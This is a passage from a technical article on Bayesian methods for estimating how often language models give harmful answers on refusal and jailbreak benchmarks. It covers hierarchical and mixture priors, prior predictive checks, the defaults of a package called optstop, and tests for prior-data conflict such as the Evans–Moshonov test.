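Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in ten runs on each of 99 prompts, and three harmful answers in ten runs on the last. With a separate uniform prior for each prompt, the estimated harm rate of the last prompt is 33%. With the hierarchical Dirichlet prior, using harmful and other answers as its categories, the estimate is about 17%, because the results on the other 99 prompts are evidence that high rates are rare. If the evaluator had fixed $\kappa$ at 20 instead of learning it, the estimate would be about 10%. Pooling the prompts in this way may well make the benchmark rate more accurate, but it also makes the one prompt that an attacker would choose look much less dangerous.

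Supporters of pooling can correctly answer that extreme results are partly luck, and that an evaluator who always reports the worst of 100 prompts without adjustment will exaggerate on average. But luck is a poor explanation here, because a prompt with a harm rate of 1% would give three or more harmful answers in only about one in 9,000 sets of ten runs. The amount of shrinkage depends on the shape of the assumed distribution, which the evaluator chose partly for convenience.

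One remedy is to give the common distribution heavier tails. Suppose it is normal on the logit scale, centered on a harm rate of 0.3% with a standard deviation of 1. If a prompt gives three harmful answers in ten runs, its most probable log-odds correspond to a harm rate of only 4%. A rate far above the center is almost impossible under the normal distribution, so chance becomes the main explanation for the harmful answers. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same center and scale, the estimate is 22%. The t distribution still pulls ordinary prompts toward the center but pulls the outlier much less.

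Evaluators can also pool within finer groups, so that the estimate for a prompt with a jailbreak draws only on results from other prompts with jailbreaks. Pilditch recommends separating groups by any factor the evaluator has varied that may affect the results, but notes that small groups need more runs per group to reach the same precision. The evaluator should define the groups before looking at the outcomes, because creating a group afterwards for the one prompt that failed would leave that prompt's estimate unpooled.

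A mixture prior is the most direct way to express the belief. Suppose that 99% of prompts have harm rates drawn from Beta(1, 500), and the other 1% are vulnerable, with rates drawn from a uniform distribution. After three harmful answers in ten runs, the probability that the prompt is vulnerable is 99.4%, and its estimated harm rate is 33%. After one harmful answer in ten, that probability is under 5%, and the estimate is 1.1%. These results match the judgment of a careful reader of the transcripts, who would see one harmful answer as probably an accident and three as a pattern. However, the share of vulnerable prompts and the distribution of their harm rates are hard to estimate, because a benchmark may contain only one or two such prompts.

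All three remedies matter less once the evaluator runs the suspicious prompt many more times. With $\kappa$ at 10 and 30 harmful answers in 100 runs, even the ordinary hierarchical prior gives an estimate of 27%. Running one prompt ninety more times usually takes less effort than debating the tails of a distribution.

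## Prior predictive checks: what a prior expects before any run

In a prior predictive check, the evaluator works out, before any runs, which counts the prior makes probable in the planned evaluation, and revises the prior if those counts are absurd. This helps because most evaluators can judge whether 33 harmful answers in 100 runs would be reasonable for their model, but few can judge whether a concentration of 20, or a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, is reasonable.

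### From rates to counts

The prior predictive distribution averages the probability of each possible set of counts over the prior:

$$p(n_1, n_2, n_3) = \int p(n_1, n_2, n_3 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

With a Dirichlet prior and multinomial counts, the integral has an exact solution, the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution:

$$p(n_1, n_2, n_3) = \frac{N!}{n_1!\,n_2!\,n_3!}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_0 + N)}\prod_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_k + n_k)}{\Gamma(\alpha_k)}$$

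Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The chance of a clean evaluation, one without any harmful answer, is easier to find run by run. Under Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), the first run avoids harm with probability 2/3. If it does, the updated probability for the next run is 3/4, then 4/5, and so on. For 100 runs the product is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdots\frac{101}{102} = \frac{2}{102} = 2.0\%$$

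For a safety-trained model, this prior gives an unsurprising result only about a 2% chance. It gives a 26% chance that at least half of the runs end in harmful answers.

The table applies the calculation to priors from the earlier sections:

| Prior | Average number of harmful answers in 100 runs | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), uniform | 33 | 2.0% |
| Dirichlet(1/2, 1/2, 1/2), Jeffreys | 33 | 8.8% |
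| Dirichlet(1/3, 1/3, 1/3), Perks | 33 | 16% |
| Dirichlet(449, 17, 17), from "at least 90% refusals" | 3.5 | 3.9% |
| Dirichlet(62.5, 1, 1), same bound with the mode at constant refusal | 1.6 | 39% |
| Beta(1, 458), from "at most 1% harm" | 0.2 | 82% |

Lowering the parameters of a default prior makes a clean evaluation more probable, but the average stays at 33 because high harm rates also become more probable. The chance of a harm rate above 90% is 1% under the uniform prior and 9% under the Perks prior.

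In the fourth row, an expert's bound on refusals alone turns into a 96% chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 runs.

### Simulating the planned evaluation

Hierarchical priors rarely have such a formula, so the evaluator simulates. Stan's *Prior predictive checks*, a section in the manual of a widely used statistical programming language, gives the two basic steps: draw parameters from the prior, then draw data from the model with those parameters. For a benchmark the whole procedure is:

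1. Draw one value of every unknown from the prior, including a rate for each prompt.
2. Simulate the planned number of runs on each prompt at those rates.
3. Record a few summaries of the simulated counts.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the summaries with what evaluators hold possible.

A thousand repetitions are enough for common results. An event with a probability of 2% turns up about 20 times, but one with a probability of 0.1% turns up only about once, so rare results need more repetitions or an exact formula.

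The simulation has to follow the evaluation's sampling plan, including its rule for when to stop. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bayesian workflow* that a fixed number of runs and a rule such as "continue until the fifth success" can lead to the same posterior but produce different simulated data. The simulation should also include the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of at least one harmful label in 100 runs.

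An improper prior, such as Haldane's, cannot be checked this way because it is not a probability distribution and so cannot be sampled. Gelman and colleagues treat such priors as placeholders until a proper one is chosen.

Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that common plots mislead when their hidden assumptions do not match the data. For instance, a smoothed curve suits continuous measurements, but over harm counts it can extend below zero and blur the spike at zero, which the evaluator most needs to see, into its neighbors. Drawing a bar for each count avoids both problems.

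### Normal priors on the log-odds scale

Hierarchical models often place a normal prior on the log-odds of a rate, which makes it easy to misjudge what the prior implies about the rate itself. A Normal(0, 1.5) prior is centered on a rate of 50% and gives about 95% probability to rates between 5% and 95%. A rate of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, which is 3.06 standard deviations below the center, so rates below 1% get a probability of only 0.1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior.

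The chance of 100 clean runs under this prior is about 0.2%, a tenth of the chance under Dirichlet(1, 1, 1). The prior still affects the estimates after 100 clean runs. The posterior mean of the harm rate is then 1.9%, and the probability that the rate is below 1% is 26%, compared with 0.98% and 64% under a uniform prior on the same rate.

Widening the prior doesn't solve the problem, because a very wide normal prior comes close to the Haldane prior and has similar faults. Normal(0, 10), which many people would call less informative, puts about 65% of its probability on rates below 1% or above 99%, split evenly between the two. It also puts 8% on rates below one in a million, and that figure rises to about 28% after 100 clean runs.

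Moving the prior's center works better than widening the prior. A Normal(−4.6, 1.5) prior is centered on a rate of 1%, puts 95% of its probability between 0.05% and 16%, and implies about a 40% chance that a set of 100 runs will be clean. An evaluator could defend this prior for a model if little is known about it except that its developers trained it to refuse.

This problem gets worse when a model of the rate has several inputs. Gelman and colleagues simulated logistic regressions, which add up the effects of several features on the log-odds, with a Normal(0, 1) prior on each effect. The simulated averages spread widely between 0 and 1 with two yes-or-no features, but clustered near 0 and 1 with fifteen. An evaluator who predicts refusals from topic, language, length and a dozen jailbreak techniques would have the same problem. For a prompt with all fifteen features, the combined effects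 have a standard deviation of 3.9, so the chance of a rate below 1% or above 99% is 24%, compared with 0.1% for two features. The prior on each effect therefore needs to be tighter when the model has more features.

### The defaults in optstop

The package Pilditch describes, optstop, uses this Normal(0, 1.5) prior by default for the log-odds of a typical prompt. Users can change it with the prior_mu and prior_sigma settings.

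Pilditch calls the default prior weakly informative because it favors neither high nor low performance. That is fair for a test of ability, where success rates of 30% or 70% are common. For rare harms, the prior strongly favors rates that are too high, giving only a 0.1% chance of a harm rate below 1%. Allowing for differences between prompts raises that chance to about 1.6% for any one prompt. For the average over many prompts, it lowers the chance below 0.1%, because when the typical rate is low, prompts above it raise the average more than prompts below it reduce it.

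For a benchmark of 100 prompts with ten runs each, fewer than one in 100,000 evaluations simulated under the default settings would contain no harmful answer. Part of the reason is that the package sets a lower limit of about 0.25% on every rate, which by itself caps the chance of an evaluation with no harmful answers at 8%. Anyone who has tested a well-trained model on plainly harmful requests would reject this prior after seeing the simulations. The problem also affects evaluators who record refusals as successes, because the default assigns the same 0.1% probability to typical refusal rates above 99%.

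How much this distorts a result depends on the amount of data. Pilditch expects the data to outweigh a badly placed prior center within about 10 to 20 prompts when performance is moderate. Rare outcomes take longer. In one of his simulations, where the artificial data had a success rate of 0.65%, the estimate was 2.7% after 120 runs and 0.8% after 910. Chance may explain some of the early error, but the prior also pulls the estimate upward. A safeguard in optstop's stopping rule delays stopping when the estimated rate is this low, but it does not change the prior.

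For three outcome categories, the package's Dirichlet version is less extreme. Its prior on the average rates is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which assigns 2% probability to an average harm rate below 1%.

The package also computes an interval for each single prompt, from a beta prior with parameters

$$\alpha = \max(\gamma\hat p,\; 0.5), \qquad \beta = \max(\gamma(1-\hat p),\; 0.5), \qquad \gamma = 2e^{-n/10}$$

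where $\hat p$ is the share of successes in the $n$ runs so far. After ten successes in ten runs, for example, it is Beta(0.74, 0.5). Because the formula needs the observed share, nobody can simulate from it before the first run, and Pilditch says himself that it is not a prior in the strict sense. It never adds more than 2.5 runs' worth of information and fades as runs accumulate.

### Which counts to look at

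A benchmark produces too many counts to inspect one by one, and a bad prior can still predict a plausible total. For a refusal benchmark, four summaries cover most of what evaluators care about: the total number of harmful answers, the number of prompts that the model always refused, the number of prompts with mixed outcomes (at least two different labels), and the largest number of harmful answers on any one prompt.

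The table gives the prior predictions for 100 prompts with ten runs each. Every prompt has its own independent prior. The second and third priors have the same average rates (90% refusals, 2% harmful answers and 8% harmless answers), but their concentrations are 10 and 1, respectively.

| Summary | Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | Dirichlet(9, 0.2, 0.8) | Dirichlet(0.9, 0.02, 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harmful outputs, mean and standard deviation | 333 ± 27 | 20 ± 6 | 20 ± 10 |
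| Prompts always refused, mean | 1.5 | 47 | 74 |
| Prompts with mixed outcomes, mean | 95 | 53 | 25 |
| Chance that the worst prompt gives five or more harmful answers | over 99.9% | 15% | 82% |

The uniform prior fails on every line. It is vague about any single prompt, but averaging 100 independent rates removes most of the uncertainty, so the share of harmful outputs lies between 28% and 39% with 95% probability. An evaluator who meant to express ignorance has made a confident and wrong prediction about the benchmark. The hierarchical Dirichlet prior in optstop avoids this problem because its prompts share an unknown average, which allows the harmful share to be anything from about 1% to 84%.

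The other two priors have the same average total, so only the remaining summaries distinguish them. An evaluator can choose between them using results from other models. Larsen, for example, found mixed labels over five runs on 12.6% to 23.6% of harmful prompts. For the same number of runs, the uniform prior implies mixed labels on 86% of prompts, a concentration of 10 implies 36%, and a concentration of 1 implies 19%. Larsen's labels differed slightly from the ones here, and larger models may behave differently, but the comparison favors the prior with a concentration of 1.

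The last line of the table is harder to accept because, under the third prior, most simulated benchmarks contain a prompt that elicits harmful help at least half the time. That may be plausible for a set that includes jailbreaks. It is less plausible for plain requests to a well-trained model, and an evaluator might then keep the concentration and lower the harm parameter.

### Checks that need the data

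A posterior predictive check also compares counts with simulations, but it draws the rates from the posterior:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$$

Here $y$ is the observed data and $\tilde y$ is a simulated repetition of the evaluation. The check tests whether the fitted model can reproduce the data, but it is poor at exposing a bad prior. Suppose 100 runs are all clean. The prior Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) gave this a 2% chance, but the posterior gives another 100 clean runs a 50% chance, so the observed result looks ordinary. The check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, as Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) note.

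A posterior predictive check is most useful for finding faults in parts of the model other than the prior. Imagine ten prompts with ten runs each, where one prompt gives a harmful answer every time and the others never do. An evaluator who assumes a single rate for all prompts, with a uniform prior, gets the posterior Beta(11, 91). Simulated repetitions contain about 11 harmful answers on average, close to the observed 10. But the chance that any of the prompts gives ten harmful answers in a repetition is less than one in ten million, so the assumption of a single rate is clearly false. Gelman and colleagues recommend checks that are likely to fail when the model would mislead on the question that matters most. For safety, that usually means checking the largest number of harmful answers on one prompt rather than the total.

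A sensitivity analysis repeats the estimate under several priors and reports how much the results differ. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) extends this to a whole class of priors by computing the range of results. An evaluator who has checked a prior in advance still needs to vary it after the runs, because priors that give similar simulations can lead to different estimates from the same data. For example, after ten harmful answers in ten runs of one prompt, the posterior mean of its harm rate is 51% under Dirichlet(9, 0.2, 0.8) and 91% under Dirichlet(0.9, 0.02, 0.08), although both priors gave the same average total in simulation.

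### Tuning a prior without the data

The idea of judging a model by its predictive distribution goes back to George Box, who in 1980 factored the joint distribution of data and parameters as $p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y)$. He used the posterior, $p(\theta \mid y)$, for estimation and the predictive distribution, $p(y)$, for criticizing the model. Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022), in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, use $p(y)$ to compute a tail probability for the observed counts. That calculation is part of the test for prior-data conflict, whereas a prior predictive check needs no observed counts.

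Gabry and colleagues argue for prior predictive checks because priors that look vague one at a time can jointly generate impossible data, as happened in their own model of air pollution. They call a prior weakly informative if its simulations cover every plausible data set, including extreme ones, and leave out the impossible. They suggest flipping through simulated data sets like a flip book. Gelman and colleagues add that experts find it easier to judge quantities they can observe than parameters they cannot.

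An evaluator who adjusts a prior until its simulations "look right" may be fitting it to the data, because the results they have already seen influence what looks right to them. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior on the harm rate, observes 100 runs without harm, and then notices that this result had a 1% chance under the prior. Switching to Beta(1, 99) raises the chance to 50%, so the simulations now look fine. But the switch also lowers the 95% upper bound on the harm rate from 2.9% to 1.5%, about as much as doubling the number of runs would.

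Gelman and colleagues reply that the check uses simulated data, so the evaluator can refine a model without using the observed data more than once. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) likewise describes it as a check of consistency with domain expertise. Beta(1, 99) is a good prior if the evaluator believed it beforehand on other grounds.

The reply is sound if the evaluator settles the prior before seeing any results, which is not always easy to verify in published work. Gabry and colleagues, for example, show simulations next to the observed measurements. Safety evaluators also tend to make pilot runs to test their software. They can count those runs, like any other data, in the prior or in the results, but not in both. It helps to write down the standard in advance and save the prior with a date. The standard might be that at least a tenth of simulated evaluations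 are clean and fewer than one in a hundred are harmful in most of their runs. An evaluator who later changes the prior can report the results under both versions.

Even without data, one can make the subtler mistake of tuning the prior until it produces only the expected result. Beta(1, 458) does well by the usual standard, since 82% of its simulated evaluations contain no harmful answers. But it gives a probability of less than one in ten million to ten or more harmful answers in 100 runs, which an update that broke the model's safety training could easily produce. Mixing in a uniform prior with a weight of 10% raises that probability to 9%, and 74% of the simulated evaluations still contain no harmful answers.

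## Prior-data conflict: definition, tests and responses

A prior that passed every check before the runs can still be wrong. Suppose an evaluator expects a harm rate of about 1% on some prompt, chooses a Beta(1, 99) prior, and then gets 8 harmful answers in 100 runs. The posterior mean is 9/200, or 4.5%, which is far from both the expected 1% and the observed 8%. The 95% credible interval, 2.1% to 7.8%, excludes the observed 8%. A uniform prior would have given a posterior mean of 8.8% and an interval from 4.2% to 15.0%.

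The choice between the two priors could decide whether a developer releases the model. If the limit for the harm rate is 5%, the probability that the model exceeds it is 33% under the first prior and 93% under the second. Statisticians call it prior-data conflict when, as here, the counts point to rates that the prior had made very improbable.

### A wrong prior or a wrong likelihood

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The likelihood is wrong if the data would be surprising at every possible value of the rate. The prior conflicts with the data if the data would be unsurprising at some values, but the prior gives those values little or no probability.

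Suppose 100 runs of one prompt produce 50 refusals followed by 50 answers. A refusal rate of 50% explains the total but not the order. If the runs were independent and shared one rate, every order of 50 refusals and 50 answers would be equally probable, and the chance of complete separation would be about 2 in 10<sup>29</sup>, whatever the prior on the rate. The developer may have changed the model halfway through. In the example with 8 harmful answers, by contrast, a harm rate of 8% explains the counts well, and only the prior made that rate improbable.

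More runs can overcome a conflict, because the prior's weight shrinks as the counts grow, but they cannot correct a wrong likelihood. Evans and Moshonov therefore check the likelihood first and see no point in testing the prior if the likelihood fails. For a safety evaluator, this means reading the eight outputs labelled harmful before concluding that the prior is wrong. The judge may have mislabelled them, or they may all be copies of one stored reply. If they are copies, the evidence is 1 harmful answer in 93 runs, which is unsurprising under Beta(1, 99).

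### The Evans–Moshonov test

Let $T$ be the number of harmful answers in the planned runs, and let $m_T(t)$ be the prior predictive probability of the count $t$. If the evaluator observes $t_0$, the test adds up the probabilities of all counts that were no more probable than $t_0$:

$$P\big(m_T(T) \le m_T(t_0)\big) = \sum_{t:\; m_T(t)\, \le\, m_T(t_0)} m_T(t)$$

A small result indicates a conflict. A common cutoff is 5%, which is only a convention.

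Under a Beta(1, $b$) prior with $b$ above 1, higher counts are always less probable, so the sum covers $t_0$ and everything above it. For $n$ runs it reduces to a product:

$$P(T \ge t_0) = \prod_{i=0}^{t_0-1} \frac{n-i}{n+b-i}$$

In the example this is

$$\frac{100}{199}\cdot\frac{99}{198}\cdots\frac{93}{192} = 0.0035$$

Each factor is close to one half, so each additional harmful answer roughly halves the tail probability. It is 0.12 for three harmful answers, 0.03 for five and 0.0035 for eight.

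Evans and Moshonov give a similar example with ten trials and a Beta(5, 20) prior, which has a mean of 20%. Nine successes give a tail probability of 0.0001, which indicates a clear conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

The tail probability is neither the probability that the prior is right nor the probability of the observed count. Under a uniform prior, every count in 100 runs has a probability of 1/101, but the tail probability is 1 because no count is less probable than any other. Evans and Moshonov recommend also plotting the predictive distribution to see where the observed count lies.

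Evans and Moshonov reject the simpler method of looking up the observed share in the prior itself, because it treats that share as if it were the true rate. Beta(1, 99) gives rates of 8% or more a probability of 0.00026, about a thirteenth of the test's result. The test's result is higher because a model with a harm rate of 4% or 5% can also give eight harmful answers in 100 runs, and those rates are more probable under the prior.

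### Why the test uses a sufficient statistic

A statistic is sufficient if, once we know its value, the rest of the data adds no information about the rate. For independent runs of one prompt, the total number of harmful answers is sufficient. With three outcome categories, the three totals together are sufficient. Evans and Moshonov prove that, given the value of a sufficient statistic, the distribution of the rest of the data doesn't depend on the prior. We can therefore use the order of the outcomes to detect a wrong likelihood, as with 50 refusals followed by 50 answers, but not a wrong prior.

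George Box's 1980 check, from which this test derives, used the complete data. Suppose the prior is uniform and 50 of 100 runs produce harmful answers. This prior makes every total equally probable. But more sequences contain 50 harmful answers than any other number, so each of them is less probable than any sequence with a different total. A check based on the sequence therefore returns 1/101, or about 0.01, and wrongly indicates that the prior conflicts with the data.

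*A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Jang, 2011) shows that more data do not help Box's check. In its example with normal data, the check's tail probability approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 as the data grow, whatever the prior and the true value, so in the limit the check has no power to detect a bad prior.

Their main result concerns the test based on the sufficient statistic. Under mild conditions, which include a continuous prior density that is not flat, the tail probability converges as the data grow:

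$$P\big(m_T(T) \le m_T(t_0)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; P\big(\pi(\theta) \le \pi(\theta_{\text{true}})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the prior density, and $\theta$ on the right is a draw from the prior. The limit is the prior probability of rates whose prior density is no higher than the true rate's, so it measures how far the true rate lies in the tail of the prior.

If the true harm rate is 8%, the tail probability under Beta(1, 99) approaches 0.00026 as the number of runs grows. This is the value from the shortcut above, which is accurate once there are enough runs to estimate the rate precisely. With 80 harmful answers in 1,000 runs, the tail probability is 0.0004. The conflict also affects the estimate less as runs accumulate. After 100 runs, the posterior means under Beta(1, 99) and the uniform prior are 4.5% and 8.8%, but after 1,000 runs they are 7.4% and 8.1%. In a large evaluation, a very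 small tail probability still shows that the evaluator misjudged the model, but the conflict may have almost no effect on the reported rate.

### Results under default priors

When the number of runs is fixed, the test never detects a conflict between a uniform prior and the results. This holds for two outcome categories and, as Evans and colleagues note, for the uniform Dirichlet prior with any number of categories. Evans and Moshonov consider this correct, since data cannot contradict a prior that favors no value over another. But passing the test does not show that a uniform prior is suitable for a safety-trained model, where it clearly fails the prior predictive checks.

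The result also depends on the sampling plan. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior keeps running a prompt until the first harmful answer, which comes on run 100. The posterior is Beta(2, 100), the same as for one harmful answer in a planned 100 runs. But for a plan that stops at the $k$th harmful answer, after $s$ runs without harm, Evans and Moshonov's formula gives a tail probability of $k/(s+k)$. Here that is 1/100, which suggests a prior-data conflict. They explain that the uniform prior does not suit this plan because it gives weight to rates arbitrarily close to zero, and at a rate of exactly zero the evaluation would never end.

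The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), causes a different problem. If a model refuses a prompt in 25 of 50 runs, the test returns 0.013, because this U-shaped prior makes an even split the least probable result. Abdelrazeq, Al-Labadi and Alzaatreh (2019) point out in *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* that a small tail probability can indicate a low point in the middle of a distribution as well as a tail.

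This is a real conflict if the evaluator chose the prior because they believed that the model refuses a given prompt either nearly always or nearly never, in which case they have learned something important. It isn't if they used the Jeffreys prior as a default, without holding that belief. The choice of prior hardly affects the estimate in either case, since the Jeffreys and uniform priors both give a posterior mean of exactly 50%.

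### Testing a benchmark of 100 prompts

An evaluator who tests the prior separately on every prompt will get false alarms. Suppose a Beta(1, 99) prior correctly describes how harm rates vary over 100 prompts, and the evaluator runs each prompt 100 times. Five harmful answers on a prompt are enough to flag a conflict at the 5% level. On average, three prompts will have five or more, and the chance that at least one does is 95%. The chance that at least one prompt has eight or more, as in the main example, is 30%.

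Dividing the cutoff by the number of prompts keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but then only prompts with 11 or more harmful answers count as conflicts. Even a false alarm about the prior can provide useful information about the prompt. If a prompt produced eight harmful answers, someone should read them whether or not the test finds a conflict with the prior.

Testing all the counts at once avoids the multiple alarms but can miss an obvious conflict. For example, suppose 100 prompts have independent Jeffreys priors on their refusal rates, and a model refuses in all 50 runs of each. Under these priors, no count is more probable than 50 refusals on any prompt, so no combination of counts is more probable than the observed one, and the test returns a p-value of 1. Yet the prior gave each prompt only an 8% chance of constant refusal, so the evaluator should have expected about 8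 such prompts rather than 100.

Evans and Moshonov also allow the test to use a function of the sufficient statistic, which solves the problem. One such function is the number of prompts that the model always refused, and its tail probability here is practically zero.

The same calculation can be applied to Kher and colleagues' published counts for GPT-4o mini on JailbreakBench. Their prior, an independent Beta(0.5, 0.5) for each prompt, predicts that with 100 runs per prompt the observed refusal share will exceed 95% on about 14 of the 100 prompts. The share exceeded 95% on 95 prompts, which is almost impossible under this prior. Their appendix on different priors measured how much the estimates changed, not whether the counts contradict the prior. The conflict helps explain why the estimates changed so much with only two or five runs per prompt.

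In a hierarchical prior, the assumed distribution of per-prompt rates and the prior on its average and spread can fail separately. Evans and Moshonov propose testing the distribution first, given what the data show about its average and spread, and testing the prior on the average and spread only if the distribution passes. An evaluator can then tell whether a few prompts differed from the rest more than the assumed distribution allows or whether the model refused less than expected overall.

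### Optimistic priors and small samples

The test has little power when the prior is too optimistic about a rare harm, which is the case that worries safety evaluators most. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 999), with a mean of 0.1%, and the true harm rate is 1%. The model has a 61% chance of giving no harmful answers in 50 runs. If that happens, the test returns 1, indicating no conflict, because zero is the most probable count under the prior. The evaluator would then report a 95% upper bound of 0.29% on the harm rate, less than a third of the true value.

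At that rate, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If one appears in the first 50, the tail probability is 0.048, just under the usual cutoff. But a judge that mislabels 1% of harmless replies has a 39% chance of producing at least one false harmful label in 50 runs. A conflict that depends on a single label is a reason to read the reply and continue running the prompt, but is hardly enough to reject a prior.

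### Measuring how far beliefs moved

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, test the prior by how much the data changed it. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior:

$$\text{KL}(y) = \int \log\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}\; p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$$

Any data move the posterior away from the prior, so the test computes the probability, under the prior predictive distribution, of a divergence between the two at least as large as the observed one. The analyst does not have to find a sufficient statistic first, because the posterior depends on the data only through the sufficient statistic.

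The two tests agree on the main example but can disagree completely under default priors:

| Prior | Result | Evans–Moshonov test | Divergence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) on harm | 8 harmful answers in 100 runs | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) on refusal | 25 refusals in 50 runs | 0.013 | 1 |
| Beta(1, 1) on harm | No harm in 100 runs | 1 | 0.02 |

This is because, with many runs, the Evans–Moshonov test compares prior densities at different rates, while the divergence test compares the ratio of the prior density to the Jeffreys density. With enough data, the divergence test therefore cannot detect a conflict with the Jeffreys prior. A uniform prior gives less weight than the Jeffreys prior to rates near 0 and 1, so the divergence test registers results near those extremes as conflicts. Nott and colleagues describe this for a version of their test based on the largest ratio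 of posterior to prior density. They concede that a conflict with a uniform prior seems strange, though it fits the test's connection with the Jeffreys prior.

The test uses no information about which kind of model to expect, so 100 harmful answers in 100 runs would have set off exactly the same alarm as in the last row. The alarm may seem welcome for a safety-trained model, since a uniform prior on harm was a poor choice, but that is not why the test raised it.

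### Expanding the prior in a chosen direction

A general test can detect a conflict without showing what kind of prior would fit better. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, place the original prior in a larger family with one extra parameter $\gamma$, where $\gamma_0$ gives the original. They then measure how quickly the predicted probability of the data rises as the prior starts to change:

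$$S(y) = \frac{d}{d\gamma}\log p(y \mid \gamma)\Big|_{\gamma=\gamma_0}$$

The tail probability is the chance of a score at least this high under the original prior.

For the main example, one suitable family is Beta(1, 99 − 98$\gamma$), which runs from the original prior at $\gamma = 0$ to the uniform prior at $\gamma = 1$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.01 makes the eight harmful answers about 3.6% more probable. The score increases with the number of harmful answers, so the tail probability is again 0.0035.

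With many runs, an expansion toward the uniform prior is equivalent to the Evans–Moshonov test, and an expansion toward the Jeffreys prior is equivalent to the divergence test. The method is more useful when the evaluator suspects a particular fault. Someone who fears that a benchmark contains a few vulnerable prompts could expand the common distribution by adding a small share of high harm rates. In an application to quantum physics that also uses multinomial counts, Nott, Seah and colleagues simulated data from two expanded families. The check built from the family that generated the data detected the conflict better. A check aimed at the wrong fault can miss a real one, so the evaluator needs some idea of what might be wrong.

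### Power-scaling

In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior or the likelihood to a power, which makes it slightly stronger or weaker, and measure how the posterior changes. They avoid refitting the model by using importance sampling, which gives new weights to simulated values from the existing posterior. Their diagnostic can indicate a prior-data conflict or a likelihood that contains little information, and they provide it in the R package priorsense.

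With a beta prior, the effect is easy to work out by hand. Squaring the density of Beta(1, 99) gives Beta(1, 197), which lowers the posterior mean in the main example from 4.5% to 3.0%. Squaring the likelihood is equivalent to counting every run twice and raises the mean from 4.5% to 5.7%, so the prior and the counts pull the estimate in opposite directions. If the model had given only one harmful answer in 100 runs, squaring the likelihood would have left the mean at 1.0%, because the prior mean and the observed rate would both have been 1%.

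The method is convenient for hierarchical models in which computing a tail probability takes many simulations. Like the Evans–Moshonov test, however, it cannot flag a uniform prior. A uniform density raised to any power is still uniform, so the posterior never appears sensitive to the prior, even after two or three runs, when the prior largely determines the estimate.

### Responding to a conflict

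Once the evaluator has ruled out mislabelled or duplicated outputs, the safest response is to make more runs. The extra runs show whether the first 100 were unusual by chance, and they reduce the prior's influence either way. When more runs are too expensive, the evaluator has to decide what to do with the prior.

Evans and colleagues suggest keeping the prior's mode and lowering its strength, $\tau$. Beta(1, 99) has its mode at zero and a $\tau$ of 98. With eight harmful answers in 100 runs, the tail probability first rises above 5% when $\tau$ is lowered to 42, which gives Beta(1, 43) and a posterior mean of 6.3%. Stopping there selects the strongest prior that passes the test, so the estimate is still well below the observed 8%.

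It is better to list the replacement priors before the first run. Chakraborty and colleagues judge whether a replacement is suitable using a definition by Evans and Jang. To apply it, one simulates many data sets from the original prior and counts how often each prior conflicts with them. The replacement is weakly informative relative to the original if it produces fewer conflicts, and the share of conflicts it avoids measures how much weaker it is. With 100 runs and a 5% cutoff, the original Beta(1, 99) conflicts with 3.0% of its own simulated data sets and Beta(1, 50) with 0.35%, so the replacement avoids 88% of the conflicts.

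Suppose the evaluator had listed the following priors in advance:

| Prior | Tail probability of 8 harmful answers in 100 runs | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.0035 | 4.5% | 2.1% to 7.8% |
| Beta(1, 50) | 0.035 | 6.0% | 2.8% to 10.2% |
| Beta(1, 20) | 0.22 | 7.4% | 3.5% to 12.7% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 8.8% | 4.2% to 15.0% |

At a 5% cutoff, the evaluator would move down to Beta(1, 20) and report a harm rate of 7.4%.

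Widening a prior does not always weaken it. Chakraborty and colleagues looked for replacements for two normal priors with a standard deviation of 1 in a logistic regression. The best candidates in one search had standard deviations of about 2.5. Much larger standard deviations no longer counted as weakly informative, because they put most of the probability on rates close to 0 or 1.

Abdelrazeq and colleagues warn that going straight to a very vague prior avoids conflict but biases the analysis. By bias they mean a high probability of finding evidence for a false hypothesis, where "evidence" is data that raise the hypothesis's probability. Take the hypothesis that the harm rate is below 1%. Under a uniform prior, its probability is 1% before any runs. Three harmful answers in 100 runs raise it to 1.9%, so they count as evidence that harm is rare. If the true harm rate is 3%, the chance of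 finding such evidence in 100 runs is 65%. Under a Beta(1, 99) prior, only zero harmful answers would count as evidence for the hypothesis, and the chance of that is 5%. An evaluator who switches to a uniform prior should therefore report the posterior probability itself, which is still tiny in this example, and not how much it rose.

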